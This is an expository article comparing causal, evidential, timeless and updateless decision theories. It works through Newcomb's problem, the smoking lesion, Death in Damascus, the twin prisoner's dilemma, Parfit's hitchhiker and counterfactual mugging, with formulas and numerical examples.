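Intervening also doesn't divide by the probability of the act, so an agent can evaluate something she is certain she won't do. In the problem with the $1 and $100 bills, taking the $100 scores $99 more than taking the $1, whichever she expected to take. The cosmic ray doesn't change this difference because it comes before the act in the graph, so its probability and the expected cost of the hospital check-up are the same for both bills. Joyce argues that causal decision theory doesn't need probabilities for the agent's own acts, although the agent may sensibly have them.

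### The causal solution of Newcomb's problem

In Lewis's form, Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses. If the box is full, the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking only box B and $1,001,000 by taking both. If it is empty, she would get $0 or $1,000. Let p be the probability that the box is full:

```
EU(only B)  =  p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0      =  1,000,000p
EU(both)    =  p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000  =  1,000,000p + 1,000
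```

Pearl's form gives the same result, because BOX B keeps its probability under either intervention:

```
P(full | do(only B))  =  P(full | do(both))  =  p

E(V | do(only B))  =  1,000,000p
E(V | do(both))    =  1,000,000p + 1,000
```

Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is. The causal formulas give these two expressions for any agent who believes that her choice does not influence the box's contents, whereas the tickle defence gave them only for an agent who knew enough about herself.

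The value of p depends on what the agent expects to do. If she expects to take only box B with probability q, then p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). If she knows that she follows causal decision theory, q is close to zero, so p is about 0.01. She then expects about $11,000 from taking both boxes, as an evidential theorist would. But she expects only about $10,000 from taking box B alone, while the evidential theorist expects $990,000.

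The smoking lesion has the same structure. If c is the probability that the agent has the lesion, smoking wins by 1,000 whatever c is:

```
EU(smoke) − EU(refrain)  =  (1,000 − 1,000,000c) − (−1,000,000c)  =  1,000
```

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents an argument for taking both boxes that uses no formulas. In it, you have a friend who knows what is in box B and can signal which choice would pay more. She will signal to take both whether the box is empty or contains the million. Since you know what she will advise, you can follow her advice without seeing the signal, or even without having such a friend.

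The usual objection is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, those who took one box and got a million had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, before the predictor makes her forecast, a causal theorist can still recommend cultivating a disposition to take one box, even though taking both is the rational act once the forecast is made.

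Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the guaranteed extra $1,000 independently supports the causal theory. To show that one act beats another in every case, we have to decide what to hold fixed while we vary the act. Causal theorists hold the prediction fixed, so the argument already relies on their way of supposing. The friend's advice seems to rely on it too, since she compares the two acts with the contents of the box held fixed. Her advice makes the causal view vivid, but it gives someone who rejects that comparison no new reason to accept the view.

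### When the causal formulas agree

Causal theorists' formulas give the same answer in the cases they usually discuss, and Gallow proves this under certain assumptions. Gibbard and Harper's formula matches Lewis's if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce, and if each outcome combines an act with a state and settles everything the agent cares about. Lewis's formula matches the imaging formula if there is always a fact about what the chances would be, imaging distributes probability according to those chances, and the agent has no special information about the future, such as a trustworthy forecast of a coin toss.

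A graph like Pearl's, together with its probabilities, expresses a dependency hypothesis. If the agent is unsure which graph is correct, Weirich, like Lewis, has her calculate the expected utility under each candidate and average the results, weighted by how probable she thinks each graph is. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their argument uses the graph only to establish that the act and the prediction are causally independent, so any causal formula that respects this independence would also recommend taking both boxes.

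The coin bet is a simple case where the formulas give different values. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, the bet's expected utility is 0 under Gibbard and Harper's formula and −99.50 under Lewis's.

Bets on the laws of nature can also distinguish them. If the laws are deterministic, they and the distant past together determine everything the agent does. If she had acted otherwise, it seems either the past or the laws would have been different. Suppose she is certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, is true, and she can accept a bet that pays $1 if L is true and costs her $1 if it is false. She thinks there is a 10% chance that she will accept.

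Some theories of conditionals hold the past fixed and allow the laws to differ. On such a theory, "if I accepted, L would be true" holds only in the worlds where she accepts, so its probability is 0.1. With Gibbard and Harper's formula, the bet scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so she turns down a bet she is certain would pay. In a graph with no arrow from ACT to the laws, P(L | do(accept)) = 1 and the bet scores 1.

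Arif Ahmed argued in 2013 that deterministic worlds are a serious problem for causal decision theory, and several philosophers have since proposed amendments. Fusco (2023) defends the theory by treating the laws as predictors of what the agent will do. Gallow denies that the laws would vary with the agent's choice. He adds that a causal conditional holds fixed, by definition, whatever the agent doesn't influence, so an agent who thinks the laws would vary with her choice should also think she influences them. The graph would then need an arrow from her choice to the laws. This restores the agreement, but only if the theorist decides what the agent influences before applying any of the formulas.

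### Death in Damascus

The causal formulas take the probabilities of the states as given. In Newcomb's problem, p may change while the agent deliberates, but taking both boxes has the higher causal expected utility for every value of p. In other problems, the best act depends on a probability that changes as the agent makes up her mind.

Gibbard and Harper illustrated this with an old story. In Damascus, a man meets Death, who says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, as Death had known he would. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, reproduces the decision problem they based on this story. Death works from an appointment book that names a city for each person. The man dies if he is in that city at the appointed time, and otherwise survives. Someone compiled the book weeks ago from highly reliable predictions.

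The man can't influence the entry, so the dependency hypotheses are "the book names Damascus" and "the book names Aleppo". Let d be the probability that it names Damascus, and let survival be worth 1 and death 0:

```
EU(stay in Damascus)  =  1 − d
EU(go to Aleppo)      =  d
```

If d is above one half, he should go to Aleppo. Suppose the predictions are 99% accurate. Once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has to conclude that the book probably names Aleppo, so d falls to about 0.01. Staying scores 0.99 and going scores 0.01. If he then expects to stay, d rises to about 0.99 and the scores swap, so whichever city he expects to choose, the other scores higher.

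An evidential theorist doesn't face this instability. P(survive | stay) and P(survive | go) are both 0.01, so the evidential formula assigns both cities the same expected utility.

Andy Egan used a problem of this kind in 2007 to argue that causal decision theory is wrong. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him −10, and not shooting 0. She is well trained and doubts she will shoot, but she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that also ruins their aim. If she is initially 80% confident that a shot would hit, shooting scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, and causal decision theory recommends it. If deciding to shoot would lower her confidence to 20%, the score would fall to −6. Egan concluded that the theory recommends an act she should expect to go badly.

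Armendt replies that Egan has applied advice based on Mary's initial beliefs to a later time, when her beliefs have changed. Once she expects to shoot, the same formula gives refraining the higher expected utility. This answers the charge that the theory recommends shooting even after she comes to expect a miss. But if she then expects to refrain, she again has reason to think that she lacks the lesion, and shooting has the higher expected utility. The formula ranks her options correctly for her beliefs at each moment, but it doesn't specify which moment's beliefs she should act on.

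### Ratification

Jeffrey introduced one possible repair, called ratification, into evidential decision theory, and Weirich and William Harper adapted it to the causal theory in the 1980s. An act is ratifiable if it would still be the best one in the light of the news that the agent performs it. In Lewis's notation, a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

```
Σ  P(K | a) · U(a & K)   ≥   Σ  P(K | a) · U(b & K)
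K                            K
```

Both sides use P(K | a), the probabilities she would have if she learned that she does a. These stay fixed while the act she is evaluating varies. Under ratification, the act therefore counts as evidence about the state, but no act is rated higher for being good news.

In Newcomb's problem, if the agent learns that she will take only box B, p rises to 0.99. Taking only box B then has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has $991,000, so taking only box B is not ratifiable. If she learns that she will take both, p falls to 0.01. Taking both still has the higher expected value, $11,000 against $10,000, so it is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither city is a ratifiable choice.

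Tossing a coin may help if Death can predict that the man will toss it but not how it will land, because he then has an even chance of survival. Once he has decided to toss, going straight to either city would give him the same chance, so he has no reason to regret the decision, and tossing is ratifiable. Tossing doesn't help in Weirich's variation, where Death knows whether the man has randomised and, if so, finds him wherever he is.

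Since ratification tests each act only separately, the theory needs another rule when no act passes or several do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Gallow and David Barnett to measure how far each act passes or fails. With two options, this measure is the act's score minus its alternative's score, both calculated given the news that the agent performs the act being measured.

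Suppose that travelling to Aleppo lowers the man's utility by 0.1. Given that he stays, staying has an expected utility of 0.01 and going has 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, a difference of −0.88. Given that he goes, going has an expected utility of 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09 and staying has 0.99, a difference of −1.08. Staying falls short of its alternative by less, so he should stay. Jack Spencer objects that in some other problems this rule forbids an option that the agent will take, even though it has better prospects than all the others given that she takes it.

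### Equilibrium

Another group of repairs uses Skyrms's models of deliberation, this time with causal scores. As the agent's inclinations shift, she updates her beliefs about the states and scores the acts again. She reaches an equilibrium when the scores give her no reason to change her inclinations any further. If P* is her distribution at that point, it has to meet two conditions:

```
P*(K) =  Σ  P*(a) · P(K | a)
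         a

every act with P*(a) > 0 maximises   Σ  P*(K) · U(a & K)
                                     K
```

At equilibrium, the agent's beliefs about the states match her beliefs about what she will do, and every act she thinks she might perform is tied for best. In the original Death in Damascus, the man gives each city a probability of one half at equilibrium. If travelling lowers his utility by 0.1, the scores tie when 1 − d = d − 0.1, so d = 0.55 and he is about 55% confident that he will stay.

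Equilibrium can also rule out some options. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example with three boxes, of which the agent may take one. Their contents depend on a prediction of which she will take:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

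If she thinks the three predictions equally likely, the red box has an expected value of about £103 and the others £100. But leaning towards red makes green look better, and leaning strongly enough towards green makes both coloured boxes look worse than the transparent one. With a perfect predictor, there is an equilibrium at which she is two-thirds confident of taking red and one-third confident of taking green. Both then have an expected value of £110, which is more than the £100 in the transparent box. Certainty that she will take the transparent box is also an equilibrium, since every box would then contain £100, but even a slight inclination towards red would upset it.

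Frank Arntzenius and Joyce both use equilibrium to say which probabilities belong in the causal formula. Arntzenius requires a rational agent to be in equilibrium when she decides, and recommends a mixed act whose probabilities match her equilibrium beliefs about what she will do. Joyce derives the requirement from a rule that an agent must use all the relevant information freely available to her before she decides. In an unstable problem, her deliberation keeps providing such information until she reaches equilibrium. She can then break the tie between acts however she likes.

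As soon as the man sets out for either city, he has reason to wish he had chosen the other. Arntzenius counts such foreseeable regret against an act's rationality, but Joyce does not.

Armendt thinks the causal formula needs neither addition. An agent should use the beliefs she has when she stops deliberating, whether or not she has reached equilibrium, because further thought may not be worth the time it takes. Finding the equilibrium can also be very hard when the payoffs and probabilities are uneven. He advises someone who recognises such a problem to just pick one of the options that would tie at equilibrium, and he believes Arntzenius and Joyce could also accept this advice. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject the equilibrium accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an option, and these accounts leave the two cities tied.

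## How timeless decision theory supposes a different output of the agent's computation

In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, a causal theorist holds the prediction fixed while comparing the agent's acts. Timeless decision theory lets the prediction vary with the decision. It still uses Pearl's graphs and interventions, but the agent intervenes on the output of her decision computation, and her bodily movement follows from that output.

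In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) summarized the theory as saying that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she implements, including its output in every other copy or simulation. An abstract computation is a procedure considered apart from whatever carries it out. Long division, for example, is the same procedure on paper and in a calculator. The agent's brain and a predictor who simulates her both carry out her decision procedure.

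### The formula

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, stated the rule in words. The agent works out the expected utility given each possible output of the computation she is now running, and returns the output for which it is highest. riceissa quotes a formula for this from Daniel Hintze's 2014 paper *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*:

```
TDT(s) =  argmax  Σ  U(o) · P( "TDT(s) returns a" □→ o | s )
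           a ∈ A  o
```

Here s is what the agent has observed, and □→ again means "if this were so, that would result". The last factor is the probability, given s, that o would result if the procedure TDT returned a on input s.

Like the evidential and causal formulas, this one has actions beneath argmax and the observation after the bar, so it is updateful. It differs from them only in its supposition, which is about what a procedure returns.

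TDT appears on both sides of the equation, which looks circular. A program that had to run itself to compute its output would call itself forever. Yudkowsky avoids this with a Gödelian diagonal, a technique from logic for building a formula that refers to itself. For each action a, the program computes what would follow if its output were a, so it never has to run itself. All but one of these suppositions are false, and it is hard to say what follows from a false one.

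### A node for the output

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* uses the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, to explain why a causal graph should contain a computation's output. Both calculators are set to multiply 123 by 456. You might know the complete physical state of each one without having worked out the product. By the usual rules for causal graphs, once you know all the causes of the two displays, seeing one should give you no further information about the other. But if you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will conclude that the Venus one does too, even before any signal could travel between the planets.

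You were still uncertain about what 123 × 456 is, but not about either machine. Yudkowsky calls this logical uncertainty and gives it a separate node, with an arrow to each display. An ordinary node could represent your uncertainty about two sealed envelopes with matching contents, because that uncertainty is about a physical event, what somebody put in them.

The new node also behaves like an ordinary one when the machines are unreliable. Suppose that two calculators show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086. If each is right 99% of the time, and you began by thinking the two answers equally likely, the odds in favour of 56,088 are

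```
(0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01) : (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99)  =  99 : 1
```

This is the same calculation that a doctor might use to combine three test results, with an arithmetical fact in place of the disease.

In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky represents the agent as a computation of this kind. In Newcomb's problem, her procedure's output takes over the role that PREDISPOSITION had in the causal graph:

```
OUTPUT    →  ACT         →  OUTCOME  →  V
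OUTPUT    →  PREDICTION  →  BOX B    →  OUTCOME
ACCURATE  →  PREDICTION
```

If there were a second predictor, or a copy of the agent in another room, OUTPUT would have an arrow to that as well.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

To evaluate taking only box B, the agent performs do(OUTPUT = only B). The variables downstream now include the prediction and the contents of the box. With the 99% predictor:

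```
E(V | do(OUTPUT = only B))  =  $990,000
E(V | do(OUTPUT = both))    =   $11,000
```

These figures are the same as the evidential ones, and she takes only box B. But an evidential agent becomes 99% confident that the box is full by treating her act as evidence about what caused it, while a timeless agent reaches the same confidence by following the arrows forward from OUTPUT.

The smoking lesion shows that the routes differ. (The 2010 paper uses chewing gum in place of smoking and a gene in place of the lesion.) The graph is now:

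```
LESION  →  DESIRE  →  OUTPUT   →  ACT  →  OUTCOME
LESION  →  CANCER  →  OUTCOME
```

Supposing an output cuts the arrow from DESIRE to OUTPUT, so it doesn't change the probability of the lesion. In the population described earlier, half of the people have the lesion, so smoking has an expected utility of 1,000 − 500,000 = −499,000 and refraining has an expected utility of −500,000. The agent smokes, as an agent using causal decision theory would.

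If she notices her desire to smoke, it belongs in s, and the scores become −899,000 and −900,000, as under the tickle defence. Yudkowsky requires the agent to condition on the known starting state of her computation, including her beliefs and desires, before supposing an output. Any outside factor that helped shape her decision then has no further connection with the output.

Under the tickle defence, an evidential agent with enough self-knowledge also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A timeless agent can take one box even if she knows just as much about her starting state, because the prediction still depends on the output of her computation, which she hasn't yet worked out. She is like someone who knows everything about the calculators except the product.

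Another advantage, according to Yudkowsky, is that the timeless agent expects the right amount of money. Someone who intervenes on ACT and uses the base rate of 0.5 as the probability that box B is full expects $501,000 from taking both boxes, but people who take both boxes average $11,000. This criticism applies only to causal agents who ignore what they are likely to do.

#### Where the arrows come from

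These results depend on drawing an arrow from OUTPUT to the prediction but not to the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares justify the difference on the grounds that a predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about its behaviour, so the agent in effect has a twin in the predictor's mind. A lesion affects the agent's choices but contains no model of the agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also recount a thought experiment from the 2010 paper. Someone offers a causal agent a binding commitment to take only box B, which takes effect before the prediction, and another not to smoke. She accepts the first, which raises the chance of a full box from 0.01 to 0.99, but rejects the second, which would lower her payoff by 1,000 and leave her chance of cancer unchanged. They conclude that the two problems must differ in some way that matters to a decision.

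A causal theorist can agree and still take both boxes, because only the commitment comes early enough to influence the prediction. The thought experiment counters the claim that nobody can coherently treat the two problems differently, but it doesn't show that the difference still matters once the predictor has left.

Timeless decision theory also has no general method for drawing the graph. In 2009 Yudkowsky acknowledged gaps in how to represent computations that depend on one another, are correlated to an uncertain degree, or reason about one another without running a full simulation. In a philosophical puzzle, the story usually specifies the graph's structure, but a person facing a real predictor who relied on rough psychological generalisations would have to decide whether that predictor was more like a simulation or a lesion.

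### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These are one player's payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

In the twin version, the other player reasons exactly as the agent does. They sit in separate rooms and can't communicate.

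A causal agent holds her twin's act fixed. If t is the probability that the twin cooperates, then

```
E(V | do(ACT = cooperate))  =  2t
E(V | do(ACT = defect))     =  3t + 1 × (1 − t)  =  2t + 1
```

Defection wins by 1 whatever t is. Her twin reasons in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

A timeless agent treats her act and her twin's as following from one output. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 2. If it is "defect", both defect and she gets 1. She never considers the payoffs of 3 or 0, because no single output leads to either. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's, with the twin's act in place of the prediction.

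*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) traces the disagreement to two ways of changing a program. Suppose that the players are programs with identical source code, and that a compiler turns each copy of the code into a working policy. We could imagine changing the result of one compilation, which leaves the other player as it was, or imagine that the source code compiles differently everywhere, which changes the other player too. Pearl's interventions are of the first kind, a physical change to a single machine, whereas a timeless agent needs the second kind, which changes every copy.

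An evidential agent also cooperates, because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin cooperates too. The problem therefore separates timeless from causal decision theory but not from evidential decision theory.

If an imperfect twin's act matches the agent's with probability m, whichever output she supposes, then cooperating has an expected utility of 2m and defecting has an expected utility of m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m. Cooperating is therefore better when m is above 0.75.

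A reader of *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, which Yudkowsky posted in July 2009, objected that identical strategies needn't produce identical behaviour. Two players could follow the same instruction to toss a coin and get different results. But the agent can take this into account by treating a probability of cooperating as the output. If both players cooperate with probability p and randomise independently, each expects

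```
2p² + 0 × p(1 − p) + 3(1 − p)p + 1 × (1 − p)²  =  1 + p
```

This is largest at p = 1, so with these payoffs the best shared strategy is still to cooperate for certain.

#### When the other player's reasons matter

In the same post, Yudkowsky said that his theory worked only when the other players' decisions were functions of the agent's own choice in the case at hand. Newcomb's predictor meets this condition by definition, and a twin meets it by symmetry. But another player might cooperate only if the agent's cooperation depends on theirs. The agent then has to predict how the other player's choice depends on how the agent's choice depends on the other player's, and so on without end. Yudkowsky had no general way to stop this regress.

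A comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes a game in which this matters. You submit a program to play against two others, which both follow timeless decision theory and can read yours. Each of those two is equally likely to face the other or yours. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0.

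If you submit a causal program, it will always defect. The expected payoff for each timeless program is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and your program gets 6. If you submit a timeless program, all the programs cooperate and yours gets 5. A timeless agent would therefore submit a causal program, and with enough at stake she might rewrite herself as one.

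Yudkowsky had claimed that a timeless agent has no reason to rewrite itself in problems where the payoff depends only on which decision it makes. He replied that this game could count as falling outside that class, since the two programs respond to how the submitted program decides. He also wondered whether the two programs might do better to defect against any causal program, which would remove the incentive to submit one. Defecting would change the game's outcome, but the formula doesn't determine whether they should.

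### Parfit's hitchhiker and the order of operations

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, differs from the problems above because what the agent observes depends on her output. A selfish agent is stranded in the desert and close to death. An equally selfish driver will take her to town only if she is going to pay $1,000 once they arrive. The driver is very good at reading faces, so she can't hide what she expects to do.

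Causal and evidential agents usually die, because the driver sees in their faces that they wouldn't pay once in town, and leaves without them. By the time they reached town, the rescue would already have happened, so paying couldn't cause it and would be no further evidence of it.

Let death cost 1,000,000 and payment 1,000, and let the driver be right 99% of the time whichever output the agent's procedure has:

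| | Driver expects payment | Driver expects refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Output "pay" | −1,000 (probability 0.99) | −1,000,000 (probability 0.01) |
| Output "refuse" | 0 (probability 0.01) | −1,000,000 (probability 0.99) |

The output in question is what her procedure returns on the input "I am in town". She is now in town. Should she pay?

Under causal decision theory, an agent could condition on her observation before or after intervening and get the same answer, because the observation came before the act in the graph. Here the order affects the answer, because her observation that she is in town is downstream of OUTPUT, through the driver's prediction.

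Suppose she updates first. She becomes certain that the driver expected payment and that she is in town. She then sets OUTPUT to "refuse" and recomputes everything downstream, including the prediction and the rescue. Her certainty about these disappears, because they now take whatever values would follow from the new output:

```
EU(pay)     =  0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000)  =   −10,990
EU(refuse)  =  0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000)         =  −990,000
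```

She pays. If she instead supposes an output first and then conditions on being in town, she discards every case in which she dies in the desert. For the output "refuse", this leaves only the 1% of cases in which the driver misread her, and rescaling raises their probability to 1:

```
EU(pay)     =  −1,000
EU(refuse)  =       0
```

She refuses.

#### Which order the theory uses

Yudkowsky has consistently held that a timeless agent pays in Parfit's Hitchhiker. In both 2009 posts, he listed it among the problems his theory handles, and he gave the reasoning in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a wiki page last updated in 2016. A timeless agent, "even without the updateless feature", considers in town that if her procedure had returned "refuse", she would have died in the desert. She can think this only if the supposition can overturn her observation that she is in town, so she must update first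 and suppose afterwards.

Hintze's notation fits this reading. The bar comes after the whole conditional, so the agent calculates the probability that she would have died if her output had been "refuse", given that she is in town. So riceissa's table of disagreements between the theories lists the hitchhiker as a case where the timeless agent pays and the evidential agent refuses.

riceissa also rewrites the formula in the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, with this probability inside the sum:

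```
P( OUTCOME = o | OBS = s, true(TDT(P, s) = a) )
```

The observation and the supposition now both appear after the bar. The post presents this as the same formula in other symbols, but the new notation no longer shows which operation comes first. In Pearl's notation, when an observation lies downstream of an intervention, the supposition comes first and the conditioning second. Someone who reads the formula this way will conclude that a timeless agent refuses.

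MacDermott and colleagues use a formula of this kind. They score an act by the causal expression, E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), but on a graph in which supposing an act also changes copies and predictions of the agent. They call the result updateful functional decision theory, and consider it a previously unpublished variant of functional decision theory. It cooperates with a twin, as timeless decision theory does.

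MacDermott and colleagues also apply their updateful theory to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees that the second box is full. They find that the theory recommends taking both boxes.

With 99% accuracy, this problem is equivalent to the hitchhiker problem. Seeing a full box corresponds to being in town, and leaving the $1,000 behind corresponds to paying. The agent gets $1,000,000 if she takes only the full box, $1,001,000 if she takes both, and $1,000 if the second box is empty and she takes the $1,000. Subtracting 1,001,000 from each figure gives the hitchhiker's payoffs of −1,000, 0 and −1,000,000. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the two theories do disagree, even though both could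 be briefly described as "updateful, with a supposition about the computation".

#### What the agent learns about the driver

Updating first doesn't quite guarantee that she pays. The figures of −10,990 and −990,000 assume that the driver's chance of error goes back to 1% when she supposes an output. But being in town is also evidence about whether the driver read her correctly, and she might still take that evidence into account. Suppose a driver who errs always reads the opposite of the truth. If she had thought paying and refusing equally likely, she is now 99% confident that the driver read her correctly, and the two scores stay the same.

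If she had been almost certain that she would refuse, her presence in town suggests that the driver mispredicted her. Holding that error fixed, she reasons that an output of "pay" would have made the driver expect refusal and leave her in the desert, so refusing has the higher score. This happens when her earlier probability of paying was below about 1%. Her expectation that she will refuse then leads her to refuse, much as an evidential agent's prior could make her take the $1 bill. To avoid this, a timeless theorist has to say that the driver's errors are redrawn for each supposed output, but Hintze's formula doesn't specify whether they are.

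With the errors redrawn, her scores in town are the same as those she would have calculated in the desert, so the observation makes no difference. An observation of something her output doesn't influence, such as a coin toss, would make a difference, because it would still hold when she supposed another output. This is why a timeless agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, where the coin has already landed. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Timeless Decision Theory* attributes that refusal to updating on observations before calculating expected utility.

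## How updateless decision theory drops the observation and then chooses a policy

Updateless decision theory leaves out this update. Wei Dai proposed it in an August 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, before Yudkowsky had published his timeless theory. Dai combined ideas from the forum's discussions into an alternative, hoping it would be less prone to paradox. The first version chooses a single action, and a version from 2010 chooses a policy. Both score options by the prior, so neither formula has OBS = x after the conditioning bar.

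### Dai's formula for choosing an output

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, S. The algorithm receives an input string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. The world is also a program, P, which runs S as a subroutine. To find the consequences of an output Y, the algorithm works out how P would run if S returned Y on input X.

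The output can also affect parts of P that don't run S. Suppose a predictor uses another subroutine that always gives the same output as S. If S returned something different on X, that subroutine would too. Dai calls such effects the logical consequences of an output.

The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it has a list of programs it cares about, P1, P2 and so on. An execution history is a complete record of how one program runs. If E is a list containing one history for each program, the formula is

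```
Y*  =  argmax  Σ  P_Y(E) · U(E)
         Y     E
```

P_Y(E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X, and U(E) is the utility of their running that way. Dai leaves estimating P_Y to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and treats how that subroutine should work as an open problem.

P_Y covers the agent's uncertainty about what the programs would compute. Its uncertainty about which program is the real one enters through U. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, then

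```
U(E)  =  w1 · u(E1)  +  w2 · u(E2)  +  …
```

where the weights w1, w2, … are the prior probabilities of the programs. A Bayesian who learned something incompatible with P2 would set its probability to zero and rescale the others. In Dai's formula, w2 is part of the agent's preferences, and it stays the same whatever input arrives.

The formula leaves the role of X implicit. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, made it explicit by replacing P_Y(E) with M(X, Y, E), the probability of E if the algorithm were to answer X with Y. X is part of the supposition, and the probabilities still cover histories in which the algorithm never receives X.

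Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, gave a plainer formula for this version, now called UDT 1.0, which doesn't mention programs. With x for the observation and V for the utility, it is

```
UDT 1.0:   π*(x)  =  argmax  E(V | π*(x) = a)
                      a ∈ A
```

Here π* is the agent's own policy, and the expectation uses the prior. The policy appears on both sides of the formula, but self-reference avoids a vicious circle, as in timeless decision theory. The corresponding evidential formula instead has E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a). LessWrong's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* says that UDT 1.0 "simply drops the observations".

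An updateless agent still uses what it sees, but not as evidence about which world is real. Its policy is like a table with one row for each possible observation. When the agent sees x, it fills in the row for x, and "π*(x) = a" means that this row contains a. That can be true in a world where the agent never sees x, whereas "OBS = x" rules out all such worlds.

### When dropping the observation makes no difference

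Dai gives an example in which an updateless agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. As someone draws the balls one by one, the agent states the probability that the next will be red and receives a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. After one red ball, four of the remaining nine are red, so a Bayesian would say 4/9. The updateless agent also says 4/9 rather than 1/2, even though it never updates.

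Let p be the agent's answer to the input "one red ball so far". The first ball is red in half of all possible orders, and the second is red in 4/9 of those. By the prior, this answer contributes an expected score of

```
1/2 × [ 4/9 · log p  +  5/9 · log(1 − p) ]
```

which is largest at p = 4/9. In the other half of the orders the agent never receives this input, so its answer has no effect there. A Bayesian would discard those orders and rescale the 1/2 to 1, but multiplying the whole expression by a constant doesn't change the best value of p.

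We can see when this happens by splitting the updateless score according to what the agent might observe, as Demski and colleagues do:

```
E(V | π*(x) = a)  =  Σ  P(x′ | π*(x) = a) · E(V | OBS = x′, π*(x) = a)
                     x′
```

The sum has a term for every possible observation x′, including x. If the choice of a affects neither the probabilities of the observations nor the expected utility under any observation other than x, only the term for x varies with a. Ranking the actions by that term gives the same order as the evidential formula, so the agent behaves as though it had updated.

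In Parfit's hitchhiker, the choice affects the probabilities, because the driver's prediction depends on it. An updateless agent gets the same scores as a timeless agent who updates first, so she pays the driver. She doesn't have to decide whether to update before or after supposing an output, because she never updates.

LessWrong applies the same reasoning to threats. Alice says that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose that a theft costs her 10 and carrying out the threat costs her another 30. Bob steals with probability 0.5 from people who let thefts go, and with probability 0.05 from people who retaliate. By the prior, the two answers to "Bob has stolen from me" score

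```
retaliate:   0.05 × (−40)  =  −2
let it go:   0.5  × (−10)  =  −5
```

so an updateless Alice retaliates if he steals. After updating on the theft, the scores are −40 and −10, and she lets it go. Game theorists usually reject plans like the first one. They require each part of a plan to be worth carrying out once the player reaches it, a condition called subgame perfection. Updateless decision theory has no such requirement, but it doesn't recommend every threat. If Bob stole from retaliators with a probability above 0.125, letting the theft go would have the higher score.

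### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov published in March 2009, the agent's choice under one observation affects what she receives under another. A powerful predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed heads. The agent knows all this. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

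Dai wrote the problem as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. In outline, it is:

```
balance = 100
if coin = heads and S("heads") = "give":            subtract 100
if coin = tails and Predict(S, "heads") = "give":   add 10,000
```

The program calls S only if the coin lands heads. On tails, the predictor works out what S would have returned. If the predictor is perfect, the final balances are:

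| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give | $0 | $10,100 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 |

The updateless agent uses both columns, and an agent who has updated on Omega's request uses only the first:

```
by the prior:     give    =  0.5 × 0   + 0.5 × 10,100  =  5,050
                  refuse  =  0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100     =    100

after updating:   give    =    0
                  refuse  =  100
```

So the updateless agent gives Omega the money. Causal, evidential and timeless agents all refuse.

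Giving can be better even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability r whether the agent would give or refuse, giving scores 50 + 5,000r and refusing scores 5,100 − 5,000r. Giving is better whenever r is above 0.505.

#### Whether she should pay

Many people find this recommendation absurd. The agent knows that the coin landed heads, so she knows she will get nothing for her $100, whereas an agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem can expect to leave with a million dollars.

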